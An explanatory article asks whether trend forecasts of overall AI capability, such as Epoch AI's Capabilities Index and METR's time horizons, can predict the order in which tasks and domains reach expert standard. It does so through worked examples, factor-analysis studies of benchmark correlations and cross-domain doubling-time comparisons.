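# Do forecasts of overall AI progress predict which capabilities and domains advance first?

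## What does a forecast of overall AI progress say about which abilities come first?

Researchers often forecast AI progress by scoring each model's overall performance, plotting the scores against release dates, and extending the trend line. This produces an aggregate forecast, which is a forecast of one overall measure. Many people who consult these forecasts want to know about the order of advance, which is the sequence in which tasks or fields pass a stated standard, such as the performance of a human expert. For example, an employer may want to know whether AI will handle bookkeeping before it handles negotiation.

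Most of these trend lines are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI models. One benchmark contains school mathematics problems, and another contains faults in real software for the model to repair. Forecasters mostly follow frontier models, which are among the most capable when released. A single benchmark cannot show a long trend because it is useful for only one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. After that, the best models all score near 100% and the test no longer separates them. A benchmark also cannot separate a poor model from a much worse one if both score zero.

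### Two measures of overall progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining benchmarks statistically. As Epoch AI describes the method, each model has a single number for its capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. These numbers are fitted to reproduce all the recorded scores as closely as possible. If one model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the shared benchmark puts both models on the same scale. The early version covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

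The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks, and a highly specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its own field. The index rests on the assumption that such a broad ability exists, but how far it does is an empirical question.

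To forecast with the ECI, an analyst extends the trend in record scores. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of every model that set a record on release. The thirteen record-setters since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, lie close to a line that rises 14 points a year. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among models without that training, the record score had risen 6 points a year. Extending the newer line to 26 November 2026 gives a forecast of 168.6, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.0 to 174.7.

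The actual frontier in late November was 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. That is four to five points above the central line, or roughly four months of progress at the trend rate, but still inside the interval. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score when new results arrive. GPT-5.2's score rose from 153.3 in the September data to 155 in November, although the model had not changed.

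The slope is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the break in April 2024, with a rise of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted the scores of later models. Two straight lines, split at the arrival of reasoning models, did best on most measures, but several steadily accelerating curves also did well.

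The other widely used measure is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the task is, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

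The tasks come from a narrow range of work. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three collections: research engineering in machine learning, a broader set of hard software tasks, and small operations on a computer. Nearly all the tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters describe the trend by its doubling time, the calendar time the horizon takes to double. Using the 228 tasks in its current suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The previous suite of 170 tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so a modest change in the choice of tasks noticeably changed the estimated trend. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in a February progress report METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated.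 Of the suite's 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, only five have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates.

The two measures roughly move together. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point gain went with about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 130 days.

### Level, rate and order

"Where is AI most advanced?" can mean at least three things: where AI's current level is highest, where its rate of improvement is fastest, or which domains reach a given standard first. These can have different answers, because AI can be improving quickly in a field where it is still weak and barely improving in one where it is strong. Which of two fields reaches expert standard sooner depends on the level and rate in each, and on how high that standard is.

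When people talk about jaggedness, the unevenness of an AI model's strengths across tasks compared with human strengths, they often confuse the level of ability with its rate of improvement. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, which is a claim about level. A model's abilities could be very uneven and still improve at the same rate in every field, in which case the fields would stay in the same order.

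The ECI has versions for single domains, and these are easy to misread in the same way. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics version and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160, so it is better at mathematics than is typical for its overall strength. But because Epoch AI scales every domain version to the same level as the general index, the scores cannot show whether AI as a whole is further along in mathematics than in software.

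### Why a faster trend leaves the order alone

The model behind the ECI, in the notation that Epoch AI uses for individual test questions, is

expected score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its steepness. The expected score is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when a(θ − b) is 2, and 12% when a(θ − b) is −2. The formula for the time horizon has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon replacing θ and the logarithm of the human working time replacing b.

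In data from Epoch AI, models improved on three mathematics benchmarks one after another as their index scores rose. LLaMA-65B, at 112 on the index, scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4, at 126, scored 92% on GSM8K but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek-R1, at 138, scored 53% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5, at about 150, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, which is harder still.

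Now let ability grow steadily from today's value θ₀ at a rate of r points a year. After t years it is θ₀ + rt. Setting that equal to b gives the date at which the expected score reaches 50%:

t = (b − θ₀) / r.

The rate r is the same divisor for every test, so doubling it halves every waiting time without changing the order. The order would hold even if the trend weren't a straight line, because any steadily rising curve reaches a lower difficulty before a higher one.

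Suppose the frontier of AI ability is at 150 and gains 14 points a year, and tests A, B and C have difficulties of 155, 164 and 178. AI would pass A first, then B, then C. Now suppose there are two skills, both at 150 today. If test A depends on a skill that gains 4 points a year, and tests B and C depend on one that gains 24, AI would pass B first, then C, then A.

| Test | Difficulty | Years to 50%, one ability gaining 14 a year | Years to 50%, one ability gaining 28 a year | Years to 50%, two skills gaining 4 (A) and 24 (B, C) |
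|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 155 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.25 |
| B | 164 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| C | 178 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

The average of the two skills still rises by 14 points a year. Someone who plotted only the average would make the same aggregate forecast and expect the order A, B, C, but the actual order is B, C, A.

A distant test comes before a near one when the ratio of their rates exceeds the ratio of their distances from the frontier. C starts 28 points away and A starts 5 points away, a ratio of 5.6, and their rates are 24 and 4, a ratio of 6, so C comes just before A. If C's difficulty had been 181, A would have come first. B, 14 points away, needed a ratio of only 2.8 to come before A. An order read off a single scale is therefore fairly robust for tests at very different distances, but fragile for tests at similar ones.

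Which test comes first also depends on the score chosen as the standard, even with a single ability. Reaching 90% instead of 50% requires ability to exceed difficulty by ln 9 / a, or about 2.2 / a. In another invented example, test D has difficulty 155 and a shallow curve (a = 0.1), and test E has difficulty 160 and a steep one (a = 0.5). The score on D reaches 50% first. But a score of 90% requires an ability of 177 on D and only 164 on E, so the score on E reaches 90% most of a year earlier.

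### When an aggregate forecast does imply an order

A forecaster can therefore use an overall trend to predict which abilities come first only if they know each task's difficulty on the scale beforehand and the tasks' relative difficulties stay fixed as models improve.

A test's difficulty is hardest to estimate in advance for the tests that a forecast is about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the ECI's method, found that difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks were very uncertain and probably too high. This is because the curve is flat far below a test's difficulty, so a large gain in ability hardly changes the score. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an ECI of 127, scored 0% on FrontierMath, and Kimi K2, with an ECI of 135, scored 2%. Two such points give very little information about where the curve will start to climb.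 The estimate becomes more certain once models begin to succeed, but by then less remains to forecast. A great deal of work also has no benchmark, so the forecaster has no value of b for it.

Among tasks of similar length, the time a task takes people is only a loose guide to whether an AI model can do it. METR can measure that time before any model has tried the task, and if it were equivalent to difficulty, the trend would predict that models succeed at shorter tasks first. But METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, had widely varying results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

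The assumption that relative difficulties stay fixed fails when something, such as a new training method, improves one family of tasks more than the rest. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests became two to three times as fast with reasoning models. Progress on a fourth measure, built from the benchmark WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML allows a model five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so the analysts could have missed a change in the trend. Still, they caution that the measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their efforts and software can check the answers. Applying the faster trend to legal advice or nursing assumes that those fields' difficulty relative to mathematics stays the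 same, and the trend itself is no evidence for that.

### Does the scale need meaningful units?

The researcher Gregory Lewis raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI capability has meaningful units. On the ECI, a step from 130 to 140 equals a step from 150 to 160 only because the analysts assumed one particular S-shaped curve for every benchmark. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the scale differently. Epoch AI disagrees, saying that the scale is linear and that a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The time horizon does have a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to hours. The 50% horizon went from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that one version update would be a bigger advance than the entire history of computing before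 it.

Lewis seems right about the units, but the objection matters little for claims about order. If θ and every b are replaced by their logarithms, or by any other increasing function, the lower difficulty still comes first. Claims about rate depend more on the units. "Progress doubled in 2024" requires that a point in 2025 be worth the same as a point in 2023. Comparing 4 points a year in one skill with 24 in another requires a common unit, which the invented example assumed. Forecast dates also depend on the scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another. A study of order can avoid most of these problems by recording the dates on which test scores actually passed the standard.

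Another part of Lewis's argument does bear on which abilities come first. It holds that benchmarks written since 2024 lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of newer models. If so, "overall ability" has increasingly come to mean ability at those things, and other tasks would not keep a fixed place on the scale, whatever units it used.

### What a forecast of order has to beat

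Concordance, a common score for a predicted order, is the share of pairs of events that the forecast puts in the right order. In the invented example, the forecast was A, B, C and the outcome was B, C, A. Only B and C were in the right order, so the concordance is one third. A random order scores 0.5 on average, and a forecast that cannot score higher contains no information about sequence.

A tougher baseline predicts that AI will reach the standard first on the tests where it scores highest today. This baseline needs no modeling and already contains most of the information in an aggregate forecast. If scores on all tests rise equally steeply with overall ability, ranking the tests by today's score is the same as ranking them by difficulty, and the aggregate forecast gives the same order. The slope of the trend then affects only when AI reaches the standard on each test. A method for forecasting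 order therefore improves on this baseline only where it differs from today's ranking and is correct.

There is room to do so, since today's ranking can fail badly. GPT-5.2 was the second-best model in the index when it came out in December 2025. The page for it from Epoch AI also gives the best score by any model on each benchmark as of late November 2026. Five of the tests on which GPT-5.2 scored below 90% are these:

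| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | Best score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 83% |
| Chess Puzzles | 48% | 83% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 37% | 94% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (hardest mathematics tier) | 32% | 100% |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | 23% | 95% |

With 90% as the standard, models passed the three tests with the lowest starting scores but not the two with the highest. The ranking by starting score therefore got the order wrong in all six pairs that these results settle, a concordance of zero. This evidence about the baseline is anecdotal and can't show how it usually performs, because the six pairs share only five tests and one starting model, and not every model has a result on every benchmark. Steepness may explain part of the result, since models reach a standard as high as 90% late on a test with a shallow curve, however well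 they do on it early. But an aggregate forecast that ranked these tests by their December scores would have made the same six mistakes, whatever slope it used.

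## Do AI abilities improve together?

The ECI assumes that one broad ability drives scores on very different tests. Researchers check this by comparing models. If the models that do best at mathematics also do best at coding, one number can describe both. Scores on different tests are strongly correlated, partly because newer and larger models are better at almost everything. Researchers disagree about what explains the rest of the correlation.

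### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks (15, according to another part of the same write-up). A rank correlation is 1 when models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

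If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on a second about 80% of the time when the benchmarks are in the same category, and about 75% of the time when they aren't. A benchmark's category therefore makes only a small difference to how models rank on it.

Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart inflates these figures, because such models rank the same way on almost any test. METR's time horizon has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), so it tends to correlate highly with any other measure that covers a long period. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking of models can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks also share as few as five models.

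Unrelated abilities could correlate highly across models just because they all improve over time. If ten teams each improved a different skill a little every year, and no skill helped any other, all ten skills would still correlate almost perfectly across a decade of models.

### A general component and a weaker second one

Principal component analysis summarises many correlations at once. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures most of what remains. If one ability determined all the scores, the first component would capture nearly all the variation, and all its weights would have the same sign.

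Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to the data behind the ECI in late 2025. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were still missing, so the analyst filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look tidier than they are, since it assumes that models with similar known scores would also have similar missing ones.

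The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to 0.19 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The analyst compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis. The first was far above the random level, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

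The second component had positive weights for tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company. It had negative weights for tests of vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five lowest-scoring models on this component were all from OpenAI, and the five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the paper's title refers to "Claudiness".

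Other studies report much larger first components, partly because they use fewer tests. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

share = r + (1 − r) / K.

The first component would still account for 20% of the variance across five unrelated tests, but only 2.5% across forty. With many tests, its share is close to the typical correlation between them, so Epoch AI's figure of one half suggests a typical correlation of roughly 0.5.

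### What is left after removing time

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured how much of the agreement between benchmark scores comes from release dates. The main analysis used 19 models with complete results on five older benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond. The first component captured 90% of the variation in scores.

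For each benchmark, Krakauer then fitted a straight line of score against release date and kept only each model's deviation from the line, which shows how much better or worse it scored than its date would predict. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark, but the deviations still correlated positively for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with a mean of 0.71. The first component still captured 77% of the variation in the deviations. By the formula above, removing the time trend lowered the typical correlation from about 0.88 to 0.71. Time therefore explains part of the agreement between benchmarks in these data, but well under half.

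The evidence for the "fall" in the title is weaker. The first component captured 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer thinks the share fell because developers had stopped following a single approach of larger models and more data, and had begun to specialise. But seven models is a small sample, and average scores had risen from 59% to 80%. As models get close to the maximum score on a test, their scores bunch together, which can weaken correlations even if abilities are as closely linked as before. Only four later models had enough results to compare, too few for a statistical test. A second component did not pass parallel analysis in any version of the study.

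Krakauer also argues that models trade one skill off against another. After the first component was subtracted, the ten correlations between tests averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. That average is mostly a result of the subtraction itself. The first component weights the five tests about equally, so subtracting it leaves five numbers per model that sum to roughly zero. Five such quantities with similar spreads have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the tests measure. The correlations that stayed clearly positive, between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), are more informative.

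### Model size

Controlling for release date does not control for model size, because developers often release large and small models at the same time. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles and language tasks. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size.

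Kearns then used factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis but allows each test its own measurement error. In a standard version, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests share. Kearns preferred a version that included model size and an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. In that version, three factors accounted for most of the shared variation, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the standard version was a proxy for model size rather than an ability.

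The thesis's own results only partly support this. A version with the S-shaped relationship but without model size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the effect came from changing the curve. A factor that tracks model size also isn't necessarily an illusion, since developers may raise a real general ability by building larger models.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyze more than 4,000 models on the same public leaderboard and reach a different conclusion. They favor an account with one general factor and a separate factor for each of six benchmarks. The general factor rises reliably with model size, but most of the benchmark-specific factors barely do. Both studies cover open models, many of which are variants of the same few originals, so their results may not apply to frontier models.

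### Why studies count different numbers of abilities

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. These were labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, the ability to predict the next word of a text. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one general factor in the results of 591 models on 12 tests. It accounted for 66% of the variation, and a weaker factor covered knowledge and reading.

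Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues included four language modelling tasks, which formed a separate factor. Ilić and Gignac included none, and nine of their twelve tests came from one collection of questions, MMLU. They had expected four factors like those psychologists find in people, but their three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or more. They had no tests of spatial ability, and they acknowledge that such a narrow set may have inflated the general factor.

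How closely abilities appear to improve together also depends on which models are studied. Burnell and colleagues included some models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow instructions, and some without. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which lowered the correlation between the two abilities. This contrast would have disappeared if every model had received the same tuning.

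The ADeLe Team, a research group that rates test questions by the abilities they demand, explains that factor analysis works on differences between models, so it cannot detect an ability that all models share or all lack. The number of factors can also change, because the population of models changes every few months.

The two early results also differ less than their numbers of factors suggest. Burnell and colleagues' three factors were positively correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51), as they would be if a general factor lay behind them. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with 29 AI models. Ilić and Gignac could not get an acceptable fit with the general factor alone.

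Studies with newer data also find very few dimensions in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions are enough to approximate a table of scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

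Models can have only one to three abilities and still be jagged, although the ADeLe Team considers these claims inconsistent. If every model were excellent at code and poor at spatial puzzles, all of them would be very jagged, but a single factor could still describe all the differences between them.

### Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

If most benchmarks largely measure the same thing, a high score on a mathematics benchmark may not show a distinct mathematical ability. Kearns applies two requirements from psychology. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If mathematics benchmarks correlated with a history quiz as strongly as with each other, they would provide no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

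Epoch AI's correlations easily meet the first requirement but only narrowly meet the second, with correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. Release dates raise both figures, so the true difference could be larger.

The ADeLe Team rated how heavily each benchmark question draws on 18 abilities, then compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those they actually measure. The overlap was highest for SciBench, at 40%, and zero for nine of the others, including tests based on law school admissions and medical calculations. These figures depend on the team's list of abilities, and a different list might show more overlap. Still, a forecast that AI will pass a legal test before a medical one may mostly reflect how much reading or arithmetic each test requires.

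### One ability, or many developed at once?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can raise only that ability. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

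Benchmark scores look much the same whether or not models have a general ability. The ten separate teams in the earlier example would produce a strong general factor without one. Removing the effect of time would not distinguish the two explanations, because at any given date some developers have more money, data and staff than others, and their models could be ahead on every skill even if the skills were unrelated. The 77% that remained in Krakauer's data therefore fits either explanation.

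Changes in how developers train their models are more informative. Hardy and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did better on the part of one test specific to following instructions, but worse on the part of another test specific to informal reasoning. That is hard to explain if developers can only raise one ability. Claudiness supports the same conclusion, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's analyst calls this only a bit of evidence for the contingent explanation, which seems right because Claudiness is a component of borderline significance.

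There is also evidence that progress in one ability carries over to others. Early language models trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks, though nobody had worked on each of those tasks separately for these models. This is hard to explain if abilities improve together only because developers happen to work on them at the same time. The most plausible account is a mixture, in which work on one ability partly carries over to others. How much carries over is unknown, but it strongly affects which abilities advance first.

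If most improvement in one ability carries over to others, the order in which AI masters tasks depends mainly on their difficulty, and money spent on coding also speeds up progress in legal work. If little carries over, the order depends on what developers choose to work on, and AI could fail to improve in a neglected field while the overall index rises. Epoch AI adds that developers would then have to pay for every gain separately, so broad progress would last only as long as they kept investing.

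Test scores can rise at different speeds even when a very strong general factor links them, because correlation does not measure speed. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by 34 percentage points a year on MATH and by 9 on MMLU, although the two tests have almost equal weight in the first component. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the correlation between two scores whether one will overtake the other.

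### How to tell the explanations apart

Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that is absent from their training data. Scores on such a test should follow general capability if one ability governs everything, but not if abilities are separate. This is hard to do because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Benchmarks also tend to get more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known unusual tests may be a biased sample.

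Two benchmarks from July 2026 show how hard it is to find a suitable test of whether AI abilities improve together. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. Models struggle with it, and if nearly all of them do badly, their scores vary too little to compare with general capability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in six domains across 83 models and found that a single creativity factor explained 81.5% of the variation. The share was still 76.8% after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so creativity scores seem to depend on more than reasoning. But training data contain plenty of creative work, so the benchmark doesn't test something new to models.

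An experiment would be more convincing than any correlation between existing models. A developer could make several copies of one model, give each copy extra training in a different field, and test every copy in all the fields. Each copy should improve in every field if they all depend on one ability, but only in its own field if abilities are separate. The size of the gains in the other fields would also show how much sooner work on one field brings advances in the rest.

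## Do different domains improve at the same speed?

Correlations between scores don't show how fast each domain is improving, so researchers have to measure that directly, in a unit that can be compared across domains. The time a task takes a human is a better candidate than percentage scores, because ten points on an easy test and ten points on a hard one can be very different amounts of progress. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, used human time to compare nine existing benchmarks, including ones for mathematics contests, science questions, computer use and self-driving.

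### How METR compared nine benchmarks

METR worked from published scores. It chose benchmarks with results for many frontier models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people, then applied its usual S-shaped curve with an added allowance for guessing:

chance of success = c + (1 − c) σ(β log₂(h / t)).

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If we ignore guessing, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^β.

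METR estimated h and β together for leaderboards that give scores for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups. Others give only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to find two unknowns, so METR set β to 0.6, roughly the average on its own software tasks, and solved for the h that would produce the observed score. With that slope, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

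The results for early 2025 were:

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, science questions, coding | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

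Videos have no entry because a video's length barely predicted whether models would answer correctly.

METR put computer use about two years behind the mathematics, science and coding group. A fifty-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months at one doubling every four months. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have caused part of the gap. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark where models operate a computer from images of its screen, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to such clicks. Developers could fix a fault like that all at once, which would produce a jump rather than a steady trend. But models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure, so clicking may not explain the whole gap.

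No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential. METR took this as a sign that AI could reach horizons of days or weeks within five years, even in domains where its horizon was then only seconds or minutes.

The range of doubling times, 2 to 6 months, is wide. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. Two domains could both fall within METR's "similar" range and have very different horizons a few years later.

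### How reliable are the rates?

When a benchmark has only overall scores, analysts have to assume the slope, β, and the estimated doubling time is proportional to it. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people the same time, guessing is impossible, and the best score rises from 20% to 80% in a year. If β is 0.6, the time horizon doubled 4.6 times, or once every 2.6 months. If β is 1.2, it doubled 2.3 times, or once every 5.2 months.

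This affects computer use most, because OSWorld's published scores had no breakdown from which to estimate β. METR tested the overall-score method on mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming, where it also had more detailed data, and the method gave faster growth each time. The reasons differed, and on the mathematics contests the likely cause was missing results for early 2024 models. On METR's own software tasks, the method usually gave horizons within 25% of the original estimates. The estimated growth rate for computer use could still be too high, and it is the main evidence that a domain with a short horizon improves as fast as the others.

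The human times are rough too. For OSWorld, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations and adjusted them because people completed only 72% of the tasks. For one set of mathematics questions, one author timed himself. Leaderboards also leave out some strong models. The earliest result on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, was for Claude 3 Haiku, although the larger Claude 3 Opus would probably have done much better. Starting with a weak model makes later growth look faster than it was.

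METR's warnings about its choice of domains are more serious. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks cover hardly any of their key skills. Benchmark tasks also take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. METR expects them to be easier than real work in the same field, but it doesn't know whether AI performance on real work lags by a constant amount or is improving more slowly. People who build benchmarks may also prefer subjects in which they expect progress soon, which would make fast-moving domains overrepresented in any study of existing benchmarks.

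### Different levels, one slope?

In *Straight lines on graphs*, METR researcher Joel Becker writes that the lesson of the nine benchmarks is that AI is much better in some domains than in others but improves at about the same rate in all of them. Becker recommends this as a starting assumption but doesn't think it is literally true. It would mean writing quality, research taste and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems all double every three to seven months, even though AI is much weaker at them than at programming puzzles.

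If Becker is right that domains improve at the same rate, none will overtake another, so a forecaster would only need to measure AI's current level in each domain to predict their order.

Self-driving is the clearest exception in METR's data. Its doubling time is 20 months, nearly seven times the three months for mathematics contests. One could exclude it because METR measured it differently and it tracks one company's product, but that would leave only benchmarks made up of computer tasks, attempted largely by the same general-purpose models. Those benchmarks can show that one family of models improves at similar rates on several kinds of computer work, but they provide little evidence about physical work or care.

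Even within screen work, the figures are too imprecise to show whether gaps are closing. If computer use doubles every three months and coding every five, computer use gains 1.6 doublings a year and closes its fifty-fold gap with coding in three and a half years. If the rates are reversed, the gap triples every year. Both cases fall within METR's range of 2 to 6 months for doubling times. METR said it didn't know whether short-horizon domains would catch up or stagnate, since OSWorld was its only example of one.

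Becker's account also allows domains to improve at different rates. He informally divides progress into two parts. The first training stage, in which models learn from a huge and varied body of data, improves nearly everything. Later training improves performance on the kinds of problems for which developers build exercises. The general part might double horizons every six months, with extra progress in fields that companies choose. On this account, the general part produces equal slopes, and differences in speed depend on where developers direct the later training.

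### What have later results shown?

Software capabilities have advanced about as fast as forecast. A horizon of 100 minutes in March 2025, doubling every four months, would reach eight hours in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. Both estimates are very uncertain. METR gives a range from under two hours to over 20 for Opus 4.5, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so models could have reached eight hours months earlier or later than these estimates suggest.

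The forecast of a two-year lag for computer use implies that its gap with software will persist. If the computer-use horizon was about two minutes in March 2025 and also doubled every four months, it would be about an hour in November 2026 and reach eight hours late in 2027, and software's horizon would still be fifty times as long.

OSWorld is a poor test of that forecast because most of its tasks take people only minutes. If β is 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon should complete 95% of two-minute tasks, and a model that had caught up with the software trend, at 53 hours, should complete 99.8%. A few faulty tasks could hide that difference, and METR points out that errors in a benchmark can stop scores at around 98%. A score stuck near 50% would show that computer use had stagnated, but a score near the maximum couldn't show whether it had caught up. Testing that would require computer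 tasks that take people hours.

Physical tasks were much further behind. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Because this is a single measurement, it can't show how fast performance on physical tasks is improving.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, allows a rough comparison of rates of improvement on real work. It reports how often coding agents finished the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

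We can convert those four percentages into time horizons with METR's curve, assuming typical lengths of three and six hours for the two groups. The 50% horizon rises from just under an hour to about two hours and twenty minutes, doubling every five months. This supports Becker, whose range is three to seven months, although frontier models had much longer horizons on METR's own tasks by then.

At 80% reliability, the same calculation shows the horizon growing only from about 13 minutes to 17, because success depended less on task length in October than in March. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. But they fit the writer Naam's complaint, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart implied. Researchers may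 also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower. How fast a domain improves can therefore depend on the reliability a forecaster requires, as well as on the subject.

OpenAI also found large differences between kinds of research work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These figures are also levels, so without the same breakdown for an earlier month, no one can tell whether the weakest kind of work was catching up.

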